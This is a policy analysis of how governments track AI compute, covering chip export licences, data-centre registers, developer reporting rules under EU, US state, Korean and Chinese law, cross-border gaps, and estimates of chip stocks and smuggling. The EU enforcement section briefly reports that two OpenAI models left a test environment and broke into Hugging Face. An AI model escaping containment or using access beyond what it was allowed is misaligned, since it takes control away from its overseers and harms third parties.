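BIS should learn of nearly every lawful delivery of advanced American chips to the five added countries from now on, since the seller must either apply or report. Over several years, these records could become a fairly good chip registry for those countries. The registry would lack chips delivered before November 2026 and any from Chinese manufacturers such as Huawei. It would also contain little information about which customers use chips below the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

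Chip factories face checks at an earlier stage. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a factory or packaging company must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless it can establish otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer comes from a restricted country. Proposals for an international chip registry would start at production, and these checks show that governments can impose duties there. However, the factory only has to find out who designed a chip and does not have to track it to its eventual owner.

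Parts of the rule may still change. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggest that companies raise the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. They also consider some of BIS's statements about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal to be contestable. Some data centres may be reluctant to describe their existing contracts in an application if they disagree with BIS about whether those contracts were lawful.

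### Know-your-customer rules and the Remote Access Security Act

The November rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers abroad. Renting chips in a Texas data centre to a Chinese company involves none of these, so it appears to fall outside the licence requirement. Proposed know-your-customer rules would cover such rentals by requiring the cloud provider to verify who its customers are.

In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that compute providers identify customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models, keep records on them and report high-risk cases to the government. Most customers use far too little to qualify, so the burden would fall on a few large accounts. They also pointed out that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can hardly recall an exported chip.

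In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a broader version that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, whatever its size. They would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The identity checks would have produced a customer register held by companies, and the reports would have given the government a small workload register.

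Cloud companies objected to the cost and warned that foreign customers might switch to providers in other countries. Reporting would also have been difficult in practice, because providers do not normally know whether a customer is training a model, let alone what that model could do. A report based on chip-hours would have been easier to produce than one based on a model's likely abilities. The department had not adopted the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports. This also ended a separate duty on companies to report large computing clusters.

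The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access over a network to the activities that BIS can control under the Export Control Reform Act, a legal power whose absence BIS has so far had to work around. The agency could then require a licence for the rental itself, including from a data centre in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill creates no register or reporting duty of its own, so its effect on what governments know would depend on the rules BIS wrote afterwards. A rule confined to Chinese customers would produce records only about them.

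### National registers of data centres

Several governments collect information directly from data centres. The EU has the most systematic scheme, which concerns energy. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive and a follow-up regulation of 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report each year to a European database. They give their owner, operator, location, power capacity, energy and water use, and server and storage capacity.

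The EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold is equivalent to around 400 H100 chips, assuming each draws about 1.25 kilowatts, as in the Amazon cluster described by Sastry and colleagues. The American remote-access threshold corresponds to about 950 kilowatts, so almost any site with enough hardware to exceed it is large enough to report in the EU. But operators do not have to state on the form how many AI chips a site has or which models they are, and a bank's data centre can look much like an AI developer's in the reports. The Commission publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

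The United Kingdom's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, treats data centres as essential services. It covers sites with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site solely for its own use. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, a developer could therefore have almost 8,000 H100s in its own data centre without being covered. Operators of covered sites must give the regulator basic information about themselves, manage security risks and report serious incidents, with a first notice within 24 hours. They would have to report a serious break-in or power failure, but not a training run without such an incident.

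Singapore's plans also grew out of concern about outages. In 2024 the government announced a Digital Infrastructure Act to set security and resilience requirements for major cloud providers and data-centre operators, after a cooling failure had disrupted banking services the year before. Companies already have to compete for permission to add capacity, and have done so since the government ended a pause on new data centres in 2022. Officials judge them partly on energy efficiency. The government therefore knows how much power each new site may use. Whether the operator fills the site with AI chips is mostly a commercial matter, although the November rule may change that. According to EconoTimes, Singapore's ministries are discussing the rule's scope with US officials and looking for ways to give legitimate businesses trusted access to advanced chips.

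Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to get a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. The permit does not cover chips that arrive and stay. EconoTimes reports that in November 2026 the trade ministry was checking whether chips that a company called Speedmatrix had brought into Malaysia had later left lawfully. With a chip registry, officials could have started from a record of who was supposed to have the chips.

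Malaysia may go further. 박 (2026), in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*, reports that on 12 November the government said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of advanced chips. Six days later it told data centres to comply with the American rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose if the United States restricts supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures including import restrictions and tighter export controls. American pressure could lead Malaysia to create a national compute registry, but one designed mainly to show Washington that Chinese companies are not getting the chips.

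China is building something closer to a national compute registry, for economic reasons. Under a plan that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published in May 2025, computing resources receive standard identifiers so that platforms can find spare capacity and direct work to it. The ministry wanted the standards, identifiers and rules in place by 2026, and aimed to connect the country's public computing power (capacity offered to outside customers) by 2028. If the scheme works, Chinese officials will know a good deal about what kinds of compute are available and where. Companies that keep clusters for their own models have less reason to list them, and the plan does not give other countries access to the records.

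The European, British, Singaporean, Malaysian and Chinese schemes would give officials some idea of where computing capacity is or, in Malaysia's case, where chips are going. None requires a data centre to report which customers are training AI models or how many FLOP a training run has used.

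## What must AI developers report about their training runs?

Governments mostly depend on developers to tell them about training runs. Since 2023 the EU, the United States, China, South Korea and three American states have introduced reporting duties for developers. Most of these rules use training compute only to decide which developers they cover. The reports deal with safety plans, tests and accidents, and a developer can complete many of the reports without giving a compute figure.

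### Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 reporting rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It created two reporting duties, one about models and one about hardware. Their legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP.

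The hardware duty applied to anyone with a large enough cluster in one data centre, even if nobody was training a model on it. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. How many chips that takes depends on the number format:

16-bit: 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s

8-bit: 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 H100s

The reporting threshold for clusters was high. Counted at 16-bit precision, a cluster of 90,000 H100s fell below it. At 40% utilisation, that cluster performs 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 32 days. Its owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster, so cluster reports would not have revealed a run the owner concealed.

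In September 2024 BIS proposed a regular schedule for both duties. American companies, and foreign ones operating in the United States, would have had to tell BIS every quarter whether they had crossed either threshold or expected to within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and planned to keep their answers confidential. Wilful refusal to comply is a crime under the Defense Production Act, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

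The six-month forecast was probably the most useful part of the proposal, since officials would have learned about a large run before it began. But BIS had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced either duty. State legislation continued to use the 10^26 figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the order inspired the high thresholds in state bills.

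### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires more information about compute than any American law now in force. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation of the computing resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time and the model's energy consumption. Open-source models are exempt unless they carry systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office only on request.

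The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The notification has to show that the model meets the threshold, so it would normally include a compute estimate.

At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in about 14 days, and 100,000 H100s do so in under three days. A developer that waited until it crossed the threshold could finish a much larger run before its notification was due two weeks later. The Commission's guidelines therefore tell providers to estimate total compute before a large run starts and to notify if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

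Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model does not carry that risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. Compute also helps determine who is responsible after someone modifies a model. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

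Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for incident reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Companies that have not signed the code must show that they comply with these requirements in some other way.

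Very little of this becomes public. Providers must publish a summary of their training data, but not their training compute. The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, but it is unclear whether it had done so by early December 2026. In September it declined to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Even a list of names alone would show other governments which models had probably passed 10^25 FLOP.

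### The first months of EU enforcement

The duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

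The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Officials have also begun to mention their strongest powers in public. On 11 September, when a reporter asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

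The most serious of these incidents came to light in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). If so, the incident-reporting duty did little to inform the EU, though it may not have covered models still being tested. By October, the lab incidents had become the first test of the Commission's new powers, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

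The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. These rules cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. The delay does not affect the duty to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### California, New York and Illinois

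California came close to regulating suppliers of compute as well as developers. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train one of the most advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed since place duties only on developers.

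All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have fewer duties, but they too must publish a report with each new model, including its intended uses and supported languages.

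Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

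Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer's public report does not have to include that number, the number of chips or the location of the data centre. A reader can infer from the report's existence that the model passed 10^26 FLOP, but not by how much. If the developer never releases the model, it does not have to publish a model report. California might still learn of the model from the summaries of internal risks, but these do not include a compute figure either.

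New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the New York law also differs in allowing fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and requiring large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. The ownership filings amount to a register of companies that doesn't cover their models or hardware.

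Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline, ownership filings and $3 million maximum, and adds a yearly outside audit. The legislature passed it in spring 2026. By July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) counted it among existing state laws, although it had not yet taken effect.

Bullock doubts the audits will work well. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and Illinois has no explicit power to write detailed audit rules, so auditors may compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Bullock also thinks a company can satisfy California's law with a document that has almost no substance, and gives xAI's safety framework as an example. A developer would find it harder to be vague about a required compute figure, which a regulator could compare with the developer's known hardware.

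### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its implementing decree also sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but the science ministry can add criteria that a system must meet before the duties apply. The developer must then assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor accidents and submit the results to the ministry. Large foreign companies need a representative in Korea who can do this for them.

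The law does not require publication of the results. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine of that size is negligible for a developer of a 10^26 FLOP model. The ministry's power to order changes matters more, particularly for companies that want to keep selling in Korea.

In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration if it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people. The measures, in force since August 2023, set no compute threshold. In practice they cover most chatbots, and companies need approval before launch. Companies submit details of their training data, their safety tests and the words and topics they block. The administration publishes the names of registered services, of which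 there were 302 by the end of 2024, and can order an unregistered service to stop.

The application form reportedly has a field for the computing resources used in training. If Chinese officials collect this information consistently, they may have a better record of training compute than American officials do, including for models far below 10^26 FLOP. But the measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could train a very large model for internal research without filing anything.

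### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The draft takes the 10^26 threshold from the state laws and limits its duties to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. These developers would publish reports on their models and would have 15 days to report critical incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Larger developers would also publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to assess them every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per day of violation.

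In return, the draft would stop states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Bullock calls it the best federal proposal so far but opposes passing it in this form, because courts might read the ban on state rules broadly. Some supporters of the state laws say duplicating them nationally would achieve little. Bullock replies that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to make the reports informative, and that it needs to build up its expertise before an emergency.

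The events of that June support Bullock's point about preparation. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The government had no law designed for such a case, and Anthropic had no established way to contest the decision.

Obernolte then turned the core of the draft into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts from 10^26 operations, and it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Above that threshold, a developer's revenue and spending over the past three years determine its duties:

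| Class of developer | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to assess the company's safety at least every six months |

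This is a safety-tier framework in which compute has only a small role. Two developers could train identical models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and belong to different classes because one earns more. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The EU's threshold can move in either direction without a new law.

Registration would produce a public list of large developers. Each would have to give the department its business names, its main owners and the addresses of its American offices, but not of its data centres. The model reports would not have to include training compute either. Auditors could demand any records they reasonably needed, which might include compute logs, but the bill does not require them to pass on a compute figure. A developer that broke the reporting rules could be fined $1 million per violation per day. Operating without a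 valid registration would cost $10,000 a day.

In late August another member, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a September committee vote and new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes Congress that month as at an impasse and President Trump as opposed to legislation.

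### Voluntary reporting in the United States

The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 executive order created a framework under which developers may give the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that CAISI also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials may learn a good deal from these arrangements about what a model can do. But Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House decided to keep the evaluation framework secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much officials learn about compute.

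Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give their safety staff enough authority, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as calling the agreement "morally binding". The agreement has no enforcement mechanism, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

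The commitment originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the board reviews by then too. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

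None of the published commitments concerns compute. Nvidia's omission is a missed opportunity, since it knows how many chips it has sold to the other five. If Nvidia and a developer agreed to share those sales figures, an auditor could use them to check whether the developer's account of its training was plausible.

### Which rules record compute

The rules differ in what they do with a compute figure once it has brought a developer within their scope:

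| Rule | Trigger | Who receives reports, and when | What becomes public | Maximum penalty | Use of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | 10^26 FLOP; clusters of 10^20 operations per second | Commerce Department; quarterly under the proposed rule | Nothing | $10,000 and a year in prison | Trigger and record |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for notification | AI Office; within two weeks | Training-data summaries; a list of systemic-risk models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Trigger and record |
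| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Office of Emergency Services; incidents within 15 days | Safety frameworks and model reports | $1 million per violation | Trigger only |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | State officials; incidents within 72 hours | Safety frameworks and model reports | $3 million for repeat violations | Trigger only |
| Illinois SB 315 (not in force in July 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | State officials; incidents within 72 hours | Safety frameworks and model reports | $3 million for repeat violations | Trigger only |
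| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP and further criteria | Science ministry; results of risk management | No required publication | 30 million won | Trigger only |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public | Cyberspace Administration; before launch | Names of registered services | Suspension of the service | Reportedly a record, but not a trigger |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 FLOP and $50 million in revenue | CAISI; incidents within 15 days | Safety frameworks and model reports | $1 million per day | Trigger only |
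| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP | Commerce Department; incidents within 72 hours | Frameworks, model reports, audit summaries and a list of developers | $1 million per violation per day | Trigger only |
| Joint Commitment (voluntary) | Signing it | No required report to the government | No required publication | None | None |

Of the rules in force, only the EU's clearly require developers to record their training compute, though China's may do so in practice. If a developer releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in both California and the EU, the AI Office should receive an estimate of the compute, while California would learn only that it exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The AI Office would still have trouble checking the estimate, because the AI Act does not expressly require the developer to name the data centre it used, so officials could not look up the site in the EU's energy database.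 Even if they knew the site, the database would not list it if the training took place in Texas.

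## What do these national rules leave unseen across borders?

A developer, its chips and its customers can all be in different countries, and each government's rules usually reach only one of them. A hypothetical training run shows how little each authority would learn.

### A training run in Malaysia and Brazil

Suppose a developer with its headquarters in the United Arab Emirates rents 5,000 H100s, half from a data centre in Malaysia and half from one in Brazil. It trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in the EU and California. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% utilisation:

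5,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.98 × 10^18 FLOP per second

2 × 10^25 ÷ (1.98 × 10^18) ≈ 1.01 × 10^7 seconds, or about 117 days

| Authority | What it learns | When | Whom it may tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Each data centre bought at least 2,500 H100s | Around delivery, if that was after 19 November 2026 | Other US agencies; outsiders only if the Commerce Secretary finds it in the national interest |
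| Malaysian and Brazilian customs | The value of the imported servers | On arrival | Anyone, but normally only as trade totals |
| The developer's home government | Nothing automatically | – | – |
| EU AI Office | The developer, the model and an estimate of its training compute | Within two weeks of the developer expecting to pass 10^25 FLOP | Foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement |
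| California | Nothing under SB 53 | – | – |

If the chips arrived before the November rule, BIS may have no record of them. Access to 2,500 H100s provides about 40 million TPP, more than three times the threshold in the remote-access rule, but that rule applies to customers from China and other restricted countries. Unless a licence prohibits it, both data centres can rent to an Emirati developer without telling BIS.

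The run passes 10^25 FLOP after about 58 days. A developer that already planned to sell in the EU should have notified the AI Office well before then, because the Commission expects an estimate before training starts. If it decided on an EU release only after training, the notification would presumably come months later. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so the declared figure could range from 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer does not have to say that the training took place in Malaysia and Brazil. California's threshold is five times the run's total compute, and the developer would need 25,000 H100s to reach it in the same 117 days.

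The best evidence of the run would be the invoices from the two data centres, each for about 7 million chip-hours. An auditor with both could estimate how much training the developer had done, but none of the authorities in the table would automatically receive either one.

In 2025 Malaysia's government was checking a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Chinese company had used servers in Malaysia to get around US controls, according to Fortune (2025). Engineers had reportedly flown in with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home.

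Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, explain why this is common. They distinguish supply-chain activities that belong to a country's companies from those on its territory, and find that neither alone gives its government control. For example, Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. In the invented case, the company is Emirati but the chips are in Malaysia and Brazil.

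### Changing the case

If the developer keeps the model out of the EU, the AI Office receives no notification. BIS may still know about the chips, but no government learns the compute figure.

If the data centres used Huawei's Ascend 910C chips instead, the developer would need about 6,200 of them to match 5,000 H100s, and BIS would receive no licence application. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world may break US export rules, but the warning gives it no information about where the chips are. The AI Office would still learn of the model, because the EU's threshold applies regardless of who made the hardware.

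In a third version, the developer uses the model only inside its own company in the Gulf. The AI Act can cover some internal uses that affect people in the EU, but this would not be one of them. If the developer also used Huawei chips, it could train the model without any of these authorities receiving a report.

The United States would have much better records if the developer belonged to a Chinese group. Both data centres would then need licences, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the remote-access rule to data centres "wherever located". BIS would learn who the customer was and roughly how much hardware it was renting. The best US records therefore cover Chinese customers and would be of limited use to a government worried about a developer from elsewhere.

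### How much AI compute exists

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates. It estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly 25% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity rose 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, the total would be around 50 million by the end of 2026.

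Ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Compute is also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The remaining 18% is spread across all other countries, including the Gulf states, Malaysia and Brazil.

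Based on these shares, even perfect American licence files would describe less than 28% of the world's AI compute, because they leave out chips in the United States and most of its close allies. The American stock is probably the largest that no government register covers.

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI estimates the sales behind these totals. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch takes revenue from company accounts, divides it among products and then divides by estimated prices. For Google's chips, it uses statements by Broadcom, which supplies them. Amazon's total depends heavily on two sites with an estimated 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them. Epoch assumes that these are about half of all Trainium2 chips, so an error in that assumption would change the total considerably.

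The country estimates come from customs records and domestic production. Company accounts are less useful because Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing location, and Notebookcheck points out that these figures don't show where the hardware goes. A Singapore head office could pay for servers that go straight to Malaysia.

### How much of it analysts can find

Analysts can locate only part of this stock. Epoch AI's data-centre database began with 13 American sites and by September 2026 covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. Epoch AI put the coverage at 46% on 3 December, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI acknowledges that a separate database of more than 500 computing clusters, last updated in March, covers only 10% to 20% of global computing performance.

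The researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements, building permits and satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its large cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They then estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, and use that figure to estimate how many chips it holds.

At a Google building in Omaha, for instance, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly matching a figure in a permit. Its estimates are usually rougher, but Epoch AI believes about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

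The method works worst for smaller sites. Epoch AI says that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing and could add up to a significant amount of compute. Each half of the invented run needs only about 3 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site would be far more important:

100 megawatts ÷ 1.25 kilowatts per chip = 80,000 H100s

80,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (3.2 × 10^19) ≈ 3.2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 37 days

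A site just small enough to escape notice could train a model above the American thresholds in little more than a month. Some larger sites are also hard to assess. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Coverage of China is weaker. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Its forecast omits planned Chinese clusters for lack of information.

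Finding a data centre also doesn't identify who uses it. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google rents out much of its hardware or uses it for other products, so Epoch AI warns against assuming that Google's AI laboratory can use all of it.

### Chinese-made and military chips

Huawei's chips are the main group outside US licensing. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced 180,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025, together about 3.5% of the world's stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so this gap is small worldwide for now. It is much larger within China, where Huawei's output makes up more than a third of an estimated total of about 2 million H100-equivalents.

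Even the American government's count is disputed. The Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 chips, while You et al. estimated about 800,000. They suggest that the lower number may include only chips made entirely within China's supply chain.

There is no credible public estimate of military AI compute. The EU's energy database exempts defence sites, and the AI Act excludes models used only for military purposes. Some government machines are publicly known, such as El Capitan, which the United States uses for nuclear weapons research. It has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. That is about 0.2% of the world total, but enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in around 66 days at 40% utilisation. A classified cluster of that size could be missing from every public dataset. Armed forces can also rent capacity from commercial cloud companies,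 and a register of owners would list those chips as civilian.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling makes licence files wrong as well as incomplete, because a chip that BIS has on record in Malaysia may be running in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

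Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Epoch AI discounts this number for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected cases. It assumes that authorities and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all diverted chips, although a footnote gives 60% as the upper limit. The median estimate from this method is 530,000.

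The other method uses the resale market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who deal directly with smugglers. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000. Because the ranges are so wide, the similarity of the two methods' medians is only modest reassurance.

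The first method also depends heavily on two cases, which account for almost 90% of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of hardware to a company that passed it on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to the press investigation that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. A chip registry would make it routine to compare the chips a company imports with those at its sites.

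The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate for 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025:

| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

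These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates differ mostly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips that reached China were Nvidia's newer and faster models. CNAS (2025) relied partly on 132 listings in Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, and called that data "patchy and likely unreliable".

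Trade statistics provide a partial check on chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, but ordinary recording practices could explain at least part of it, because an importing country may record where goods were made while the exporting country records where they are shipped next.

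Researchers who count only documented shipments find far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the total, and the Supermicro case alone involves almost 200 times the value of those 50 shipments.

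The main unknown is how much chip smuggling goes undetected. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise says it matters greatly whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. If the allegations of 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are accurate, the total would be 600,000 at 50% and 3 million at 90%. BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas checks, none of which provides a reliable estimate of the smuggling it misses.

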